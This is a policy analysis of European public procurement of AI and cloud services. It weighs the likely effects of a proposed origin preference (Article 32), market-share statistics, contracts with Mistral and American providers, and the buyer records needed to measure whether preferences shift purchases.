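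A preference might therefore help a town whose only bidder for AI tenders is an American reseller, if it persuades a European developer to bid, as preferences helped the less effective Russian officials. A ministry with five strong bidders has more to lose. But Russia's auctions were for standard goods at the lowest price, and running them takes far less skill than running a tender for an AI assistant, so a small town could attract a second bidder and still choose badly.

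The preference in the proposed Act could also be much larger than California's 5%. The suggested 15 points out of 120 could offset a price 50% higher. In the Californian simulations, preferences of that size raised the cost of some projects by about 8%. Few bidders will lead by all 15 points, but the small effects of the 5% rule are still a poor basis for predicting what Article 32 would cost.

The effect on entry could be weaker than in California. An American cloud company can earn points under Article 32 by offering a Mistral model, so it has less reason not to bid than a large construction firm, which can't easily become a small one.

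**Quality.** Firms bidding to repair a road must all meet the same specification, so they compete mostly on price. AI models differ much more in quality. If a ministry awarded 60 quality points in proportion to the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 would get 60 and Mistral's Large 4 about 27. No lead in added value could close that gap, so Large 4 would need a much lower price to win. On a simple task such as summarising letters, both models might earn more than 50 points, and the preference could decide the award. A preference should therefore change more winners in routine purchases than in demanding ones, and help European developers least at the frontier, where they are furthest behind.

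An AI supplier may replace its model several times during a four-year contract, whereas a road contractor delivers the road it bid for. A bidder could earn points for a European model in January and switch to an American one in June, and even a perfect study of contract awards would miss the change. Buyers that give points for a model's origin should require the supplier to keep to that origin, or at least to ask permission before changing it.

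**Switching costs.** A ministry that changes its AI supplier has to move data, reconnect other software and retrain staff, whereas California can hire a different firm for its next road without rebuilding the last one. If switching cost €200,000 on a €1 million contract and the tender counted that cost, a newcomer would start with a 20% disadvantage, four times what a 5% preference offsets. A modest preference would then rarely displace an incumbent American supplier. It could matter more in a ministry's first AI purchase, because the winner would have the same incumbent's advantage at renewal. Studies that examine one award at a time would underestimate both effects.

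A preference based on the seller's address would mostly change which company signs the contract. Foreign companies already sell through local firms, as the indirect awards in the Commission's study show. Article 32 avoids part of this problem by rewarding technology developed in the Union. But to measure any shift towards European models, Europe would need records of where base models were developed. The Russian study could measure a shift towards domestic products only for medicines, because only those data recorded where the product was made.

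If the Act passes, buyers could collect much of the missing evidence with little extra work. Each could report every bid's marks with and without the added-value points, along with the name and developer of the base model. The Commission could then count how often the points changed the winner, as Krasnokutskaya and Seim did for California. Measuring changes in prices and in which firms bid would also require a comparison group. Because the Act exempts publicly owned utilities, researchers could compare AI purchases by cities with those by municipal water companies, before and after the rule takes effect.

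## What European buyers of AI have chosen

European buyers still spend most of their cloud budgets with American companies, and European providers have not increased their market share since 2022. Sales of European AI models have grown quickly from a very small base, mostly at one company, Mistral. A few governments have chosen Mistral for prominent projects, while other public bodies have chosen American models. There is more evidence about which contracts buyers signed than about why they signed them or how much they use what they bought.

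### Cloud market shares

The European Commission puts EU cloud providers' share of their home market at 29% in 2017 and 15% since 2022. The same figures appear in *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) by Synergy Research Group, an American market research company. Synergy counts all of Europe, including the United Kingdom, one of the region's two largest cloud markets, so the share within the 27 EU countries may be somewhat different.

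European providers more than tripled their cloud revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion, so their share fell from 29% to 15%. They earned about €9 billion in 2024. If they had kept their 29% share, they would have earned nearly €18 billion.

European providers have kept pace with the market since 2022. Synergy expected the market to grow by about 24% in 2025, so European providers would have had to grow by about 32% that year to raise their share by one percentage point. They could therefore win many new customers who care about sovereignty without visibly raising their market share.

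Public contracts are also small compared with the market. The Commission's sovereign cloud tender is worth at most €30 million a year, or about 0.05% of European cloud spending in 2024.

American companies invest some €10 billion in Europe every quarter, according to Synergy Research Group. Over a year, that is more than four times what all European providers together earned from cloud services in 2024. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, calls it "an impossible hill to climb" for anyone challenging the leaders. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) adds that customers stay with the large American clouds because they offer more services and because companies have built them into their own systems. Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms replace the US giants?* (2026) describes the European alternatives as growing but still a fraction of the size.

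The 15% figure probably understates how many buyers want sovereignty, because some of them buy "sovereign" services from American companies. A ministry that moves to Amazon's European "sovereign cloud" still counts as an American company's customer. In its proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act, the European Commission writes that such products "do not address the core sovereignty issues", because they are still subject to foreign laws and could still be disrupted.

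### Why other published shares differ

Several other figures circulate, most of them from older Synergy releases. Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share* reports that European providers' share fell from 27% at the beginning of 2017 to well under 16% in mid-2021. TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players* covers a later release, in which the share fell from 27% to 13%. A chart by EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, shows a fall from 27% to 15% by 2024.

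Synergy has probably revised its estimates or changed which services it counts, because the different dates don't explain why the starting point moved from 27% to 29%. European providers were losing share, so the figure for the beginning of 2017 (27%) should be higher than the figure for the whole year (29%). Either change would also explain how the share could have fallen to 13% in the older series but held steady at 15% in the newer one. Comparing the 13% with the 15% would suggest a European recovery that may not have happened.

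The most extreme figure is a fall from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020, which Raconteur attributes to a 2024 report by the AI Now Institute, an American research group. This is hard to reconcile with Synergy's older series, which gives well under 16% for mid-2021 and 13% in the later release. A copying error may explain the difference, since a fall *by* 10 percentage points from 26% would give 16%.

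All these series show that European providers lost a large part of their share after 2017, but none measures which AI models buyers choose. Synergy counts infrastructure, development platforms and privately hosted clouds by the company that provides them, whichever AI models run on them. A bank that runs a Mistral model on Amazon's cloud therefore adds to the American share.

### Public orders for European clouds

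Public tenders are more direct evidence of a preference than market totals. Le Monde Informatique, summarising a Reuters analysis of 23 November 2026, reports that buyers increasingly ask who controls a service day to day, who holds the encryption keys and how they could move to another supplier. In April, the Dutch government signed a framework agreement with the German provider STACKIT and said the agreement would help it depend less on suppliers from outside Europe. The Commission chose STACKIT and three other groups in its own tender the same month.

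凤凰网's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Reuters analysis, names three more buyers that have put sovereignty conditions into tenders: the Danish state railway DSB, Swiss federal bodies and German public broadcasters. An American company might still meet these conditions. Google Cloud says it has noticed the same interest in encryption keys and exit plans, and it sells both.

The Dutch and Commission contracts are stronger evidence because the buyers chose European suppliers. So are the French government's recorded cloud orders, 63% of which went to French companies between 2020 and 2024. But these are all purchases of cloud services, and a buyer that prefers a European cloud may not care who trained the model running on it.

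### Public contracts for AI models

In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement to run Mistral's models on national infrastructure. TIME (2026) calls it one of Europe's first major sovereign AI procurements. The agreement is the clearest case of a large European public body choosing a European-trained model.

A framework agreement sets the terms for later orders, often without obliging the buyer to place any, so the signature doesn't show how much the armed forces use the models. The ministry is also an unusual buyer, because some defence purchases fall outside the ordinary procurement rules and an army needs systems that work without a connection to a foreign supplier. A town hall that picked Mistral over ChatGPT in an open competition would be better evidence about ordinary purchasing.

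The French government has also had civil servants test an assistant based on Mistral's models. A trial commits a government to little, and officials may try several products before choosing one.

At a Berlin summit on digital sovereignty in November 2025, France and Germany announced a larger plan to work with Mistral and the German software company SAP on AI for public administration. They aimed to sign a binding agreement by mid-2026. The announcement is good evidence of what ministers wanted but weak evidence of what officials would choose, because the governments named the companies at the outset instead of comparing rival bids.

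Two months before the Berlin summit, SAP had also announced "OpenAI for Germany", a plan to offer OpenAI's models to German public bodies through an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's cloud technology. A German agency that signs a contract with SAP could therefore get a French model from Mistral or an American one from OpenAI. A contract database that lists only the supplier would show a German company in both cases.

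Luxembourg announced a partnership with Mistral in 2025 and, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, became a shareholder in September 2026. The shareholding gives the government a financial interest in the company's success, so future orders from Luxembourg will be poor evidence that Mistral offers the best value. A ministry that buys from Mistral would need to show losing bidders that the state's stake did not influence the award.

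Public bodies have chosen American models too. In 2024 the European Parliament's archives adopted an assistant that answers questions about historical documents using Anthropic's Claude, accessed through Amazon's cloud. Less than two years later, Parliament passed its resolution on reducing dependence on foreign technology. Estonia announced in February 2025 that it would give secondary-school students access to ChatGPT Edu, the education version of OpenAI's chatbot.

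| Public buyer | Supplier | Kind of commitment | Value as evidence of what the buyer prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| French armed forces | Mistral | Framework agreement | Strong for defence, limited for other buyers |
| French civil service | Mistral | Trial | Limited |
| France and Germany | Mistral and SAP | Announced plan | Weak until agencies place orders |
| Luxembourg | Mistral | Partnership, then shareholding | Limited, because the state is also an investor |
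| European Parliament archives | Anthropic, through Amazon | Working service | Good for one small use |
| Estonia | OpenAI | Announced national programme | Good for schools, limited for other public services |

These cases are too few and too different to show whether European buyers favour European models overall. But they show that a government's public support for sovereignty is a poor guide to what its individual departments or institutions will use.

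Much public use of American AI may never appear as an AI contract, because the model is built into office software. A study for the European Parliament's industry committee, cited in the Parliament's briefing on the proposed Act, found that American companies dominate almost every major layer of software. Government purchases of European models, by contrast, tend to make the news, so a list compiled from press reports would make these models look more common in government than they are.

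### Mistral's sales and customers

Mistral probably passed $100 million in annual sales in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Europe's Mistral AI likely surpasses $100 million in sales amid global growth*, which cites the Financial Times. In early 2026 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the newspaper that annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. The company aimed for $1 billion by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*.

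Annualised revenue projects revenue from a recent short period over a year. A company that earned $33 million in January has annualised revenue of about $400 million, even if it earned far less in the previous twelve months. The starting point for Mistral's growth is also uncertain. Mensch said in 2025 that revenue had tripled since early that year. Tripling to $100 million implies a start of about $33 million, not $20 million. Growth was very fast on either figure, but the headline's "twentyfold" depends on the lower one.

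Even if all $400 million had come from Europe, it would have equalled only about 0.6% of European spending on cloud infrastructure in 2024. Some of it came from elsewhere, since Mensch credited the earlier growth to customers "in Europe and outside the U.S.", and Mistral now operates in 20 countries. Revenue from customers in Asia or the Middle East is evidence that Mistral is competitive, but not of what Europeans prefer.

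TIME counted more than 100 major corporate clients in April 2026, including the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, the French energy company TotalEnergies and the British bank HSBC. Spread over about 100 clients, $400 million would average at most around $4 million a year each, which suggests that at least some of them are doing more than small trials. But the same companies may spend more on American models. Large firms often use several suppliers, and a customer list doesn't show each supplier's share.

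Some customers have other reasons to support Mistral. ASML led its previous funding round, so it gains as a shareholder when Mistral grows. HSBC is not among the investors named in Mistral's September announcement, so its decision to buy from Mistral is somewhat better evidence of commercial appeal. HSBC is also based outside the EU, so no EU procurement rule or subsidy explains its choice.

Most of Mistral's known customers are private companies, which don't have to follow the public procurement rules and could choose the model they liked. Mistral's growth therefore shows that a European developer can find buyers without rules that favour it, but not how many more buyers such rules would bring.

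### What buyers say in surveys

In a 2026 survey by the German industry association Bitkom, 85% of companies said Germany depends too much on American cloud providers. Non-European providers receive about 85% of European cloud spending, which suggests that many companies are contributing to a dependence they disapprove of.

Many readers learned of the result from companies that sell alternatives. OpenCloud, a German company that competes with American software, highlights it on its website in *Bitkom Cloud Report 2026*. Bitkom, the sponsor, has large American technology companies among its members and no obvious interest in a high number, so its interests probably don't explain the 85%. The wording matters more, because a manager can believe that Germany is too dependent and still renew a Microsoft contract. Switching would cost that manager's company a lot and barely change the country's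 position.

When asked about trade-offs in the CUDO Compute survey, 43% of respondents put cost and performance ahead of sovereignty, though the company sells computing power and so also has an interest in the answer. The two surveys' results are compatible, since a buyer can value independence and still refuse to pay much for it.

The Commission also consulted buyers while preparing the proposed Act. Its consultants conducted more than 60 interviews and received over 250 survey replies. Public bodies supported the option the Commission later chose, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026). They particularly liked the idea of sharing idle computing capacity and wanted clearer guidance on protecting critical services. Cloud and AI providers also supported the option, partly because independent audits would end "sovereign-washing". Non-EU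 providers stressed that the market should stay open.

These replies are useful evidence of support for a policy but a poor guide to what respondents will buy, because a public body can welcome joint procurement for its lower prices and then use it to buy an American model. Organisations that answer a consultation also tend to be those with the most at stake.

Sellers of European products report rising demand. Nextcloud, a German company that makes file-sharing software, says demand has grown fivefold since President Trump's second term began in January 2025. T-Systems, the IT services arm of Deutsche Telekom, says demand for its sovereign cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025. Neither claim includes a starting figure, so the growth could be from a small base, and "demand" could include enquiries as well as signed contracts.

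Computer Weekly's *Europe's sovereignty ambitions stall at the procurement desk* (2026), a report from Nextcloud's own conference in Munich, concludes that purchasing decisions will test Europe's ambitions more than technology will. A survey could help by asking companies which model they bought last, which others they considered, and how much extra they paid for the one they chose.

### Purchases after June 2026

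The US order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 should have made European developers more attractive to buyers, and executives do mention it. According to 凤凰网, Christine Knackfuss-Nikolic, chief sovereignty officer of T-Systems, cited export restrictions on some AI models as one reason European customers worry about dependence. She also mentioned the International Criminal Court, which temporarily lost access to Microsoft services.

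But she says that in 2025 sovereignty went from a topic of discussion to a factor in purchases. The best-known purchases fit that account. The French armed forces signed with Mistral in January 2026, and the Dutch government and the Commission chose their cloud suppliers in April. The June order cannot have caused any of these. The growth that Nextcloud and T-Systems report also started well before June, so we can't tell from their figures whether demand accelerated afterwards.

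Mistral's customer numbers cover a more useful period. It had more than 100 large corporate clients in April and over 125 in September. At face value, the number grew by about a quarter in five months, but both figures are minimums, and Mistral may have changed its definition of a large client between them. About six weeks of that period came before the order, and there is no earlier count to show whether 25 new clients in five months was more than usual.

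Worldwide data for July to September show no sign that customers abandoned Anthropic. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that Anthropic entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time that quarter. Amazon's share of the world market fell by three percentage points over the year, but Google, also an American company, gained three. Worldwide figures could hide a move away from American suppliers in Europe, but only a modest or recent one.

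American companies' accounts are no more informative. *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (Fröhlich, 2026) covers the second-quarter results of the main American suppliers of storage and servers. Dell's storage sales rose by 26% and NetApp's total sales by 30%, but neither company publishes enough regional detail to show what happened in Europe. Heavy spending on AI equipment, mostly in the United States, could be hiding a fall in European sales.

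IBM is a partial exception. Its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose by 4.1%, but its German revenue fell by 5.5%, or 7.5% after adjusting for exchange rates. The German fall could have come from customers turning away from IBM, or from a few large contracts that ended or slipped into the next quarter. Fröhlich points out that the figures cover IBM's entire business and that the quarter ended less than three weeks after the order.

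The Bitkom survey isn't useful for this period either. Its report is dated 17 June, five days after the order, so most companies must have answered before the order.

An effect on public purchasing would take longer to appear. A ministry that decided in June to look for an alternative would first have to run a tender, and many such contracts would not be recorded before 2027. Private companies can move faster, and some may have added a second supplier while keeping the first. In that case, a European developer would gain a customer, but Anthropic's sales would stay the same.

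In February, Gartner (2026) had already predicted a larger shift. It forecast that worldwide spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure would rise 36% to $80 billion in 2026, and that 20% of current workloads would move from global to local providers. It also expected 80% of the spending to come from new projects or from older systems not yet in any cloud. If that is right, existing customers of American clouds will mostly stay, and European suppliers will have to win new projects.

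### Other explanations for the same choices

Each apparent success for sovereignty has at least one other plausible cause.

| What happened | What else could explain it | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The French armed forces chose Mistral | They needed a model that runs offline, or ministers wanted a French supplier | Whether they tested American open-weight models, and the results |
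| Mistral's revenue multiplied | Spending on AI rose everywhere, and its models are cheap to run | How much the same customers spent on American models |
| The Dutch government chose STACKIT | STACKIT may have offered a good price or service | The losing bids and their marks |
| Demand rose at Nextcloud and T-Systems | Cloud outages, or new rules for banks and critical services | Customers' stated reasons for switching |
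| IBM's German revenue fell | Contract timing or a weak market | Results for IBM's competitors in Germany |

A preference for **open weights** is the hardest explanation to separate from a preference for European developers. TIME notes that Mistral helps customers run its models on their own infrastructure, which appeals to companies and governments that don't want sensitive data to leave their systems. A buyer that insists on running a strong model itself must rule out Claude and GPT-6, whether or not it prefers a European developer.

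Such a buyer can also choose Chinese and American open-weight models, and the best Chinese ones outperform Mistral's on general tests. If it picks Mistral anyway, distrust of China probably played a part. That is a preference about origin, but only a comparison with an American open-weight model of similar quality would show whether the buyer also prefers European models to American ones.

Price could matter most in routine work. A company that sorts millions of invoices may choose a small Mistral model because it is cheap and good enough, without considering sovereignty. The same company might use Claude to write software. Its spending would then depend on the difficulty of the task, and anyone who looked only at its invoice sorting would overestimate its preference for European AI.

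Language does little to explain the French orders, because the leading American models also write good French. It would be a stronger reason for a Latvian ministry to choose TildeOpen, a model built for smaller European languages.

**Available capacity** may also decide some purchases. Raconteur reports that rental capacity on recent Nvidia processors was fully booked until August or September 2026, so a buyer may sign with whichever supplier can start soonest. This could favour Mistral, which has its own data centres, or a large American cloud with more machines.

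Regulation explains part of the interest in European clouds. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, requires banks to examine how much they rely on outside technology suppliers, and the NIS2 directive has a similar effect in sectors such as energy and health. Neither law requires companies to buy from European suppliers. A bank could satisfy its supervisor by adding a second American supplier, but some will choose a European one because that also reduces another risk.

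A direct political decision is the most likely explanation for the Franco-German plan, and perhaps for the French defence agreement. Such a decision may still be a good one, but an official in Portugal can learn little from it about whether Mistral would win an ordinary tender there.

### Records that would settle the matter

To measure the effect of Article 32, researchers would need records of the base models that buyers use. These records would also show whether buyers prefer European models today. They should list the seller and the host separately, since SAP works with both Mistral and OpenAI. Buyers should update them whenever the supplier replaces the model.

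As it stands, the proposed Act would not record which models governments buy. Article 33 would make governments monitor their purchases of innovative cloud services and AI, but its target concerns small firms. A government could report its spending accurately without showing whether it had bought EuroLLM or Claude. A small amendment could fix this by adding the base model's developer to the reporting form.

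Records of use matter as much as records of purchase, because spending may not reflect which models officials use. A hypothetical ministry might pay €500,000 a year for a Mistral assistant and receive an American assistant as part of its office software. If officials send 100 million tokens a month to the Mistral assistant and 900 million to the American one, Mistral gets 100% of the spending that the ministry records as AI, but only 10% of the use. Suppliers already count tokens for billing or capacity planning, so a ministry could contractually require them to report monthly totals without collecting what its staff wrote.

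Researchers would also need enough contracts to detect a change after a new rule. If European models won 15% of public AI contracts before the rule, a study would need about 250 comparable contracts from before it and 250 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a rise to 20% would take about 900 from each period. Few countries sign that many AI contracts in a year, so governments would have to record the same details in the same format and pool their data.

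The data should start well before the rule takes effect. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell whether a rise in European purchases after 2029 came from the rule, a trend that began in 2025 or a better model from Mistral. Public bodies still have their contracts and invoices from before the June 2026 order, and could add the name of the model to these records while the officials who chose it remember.
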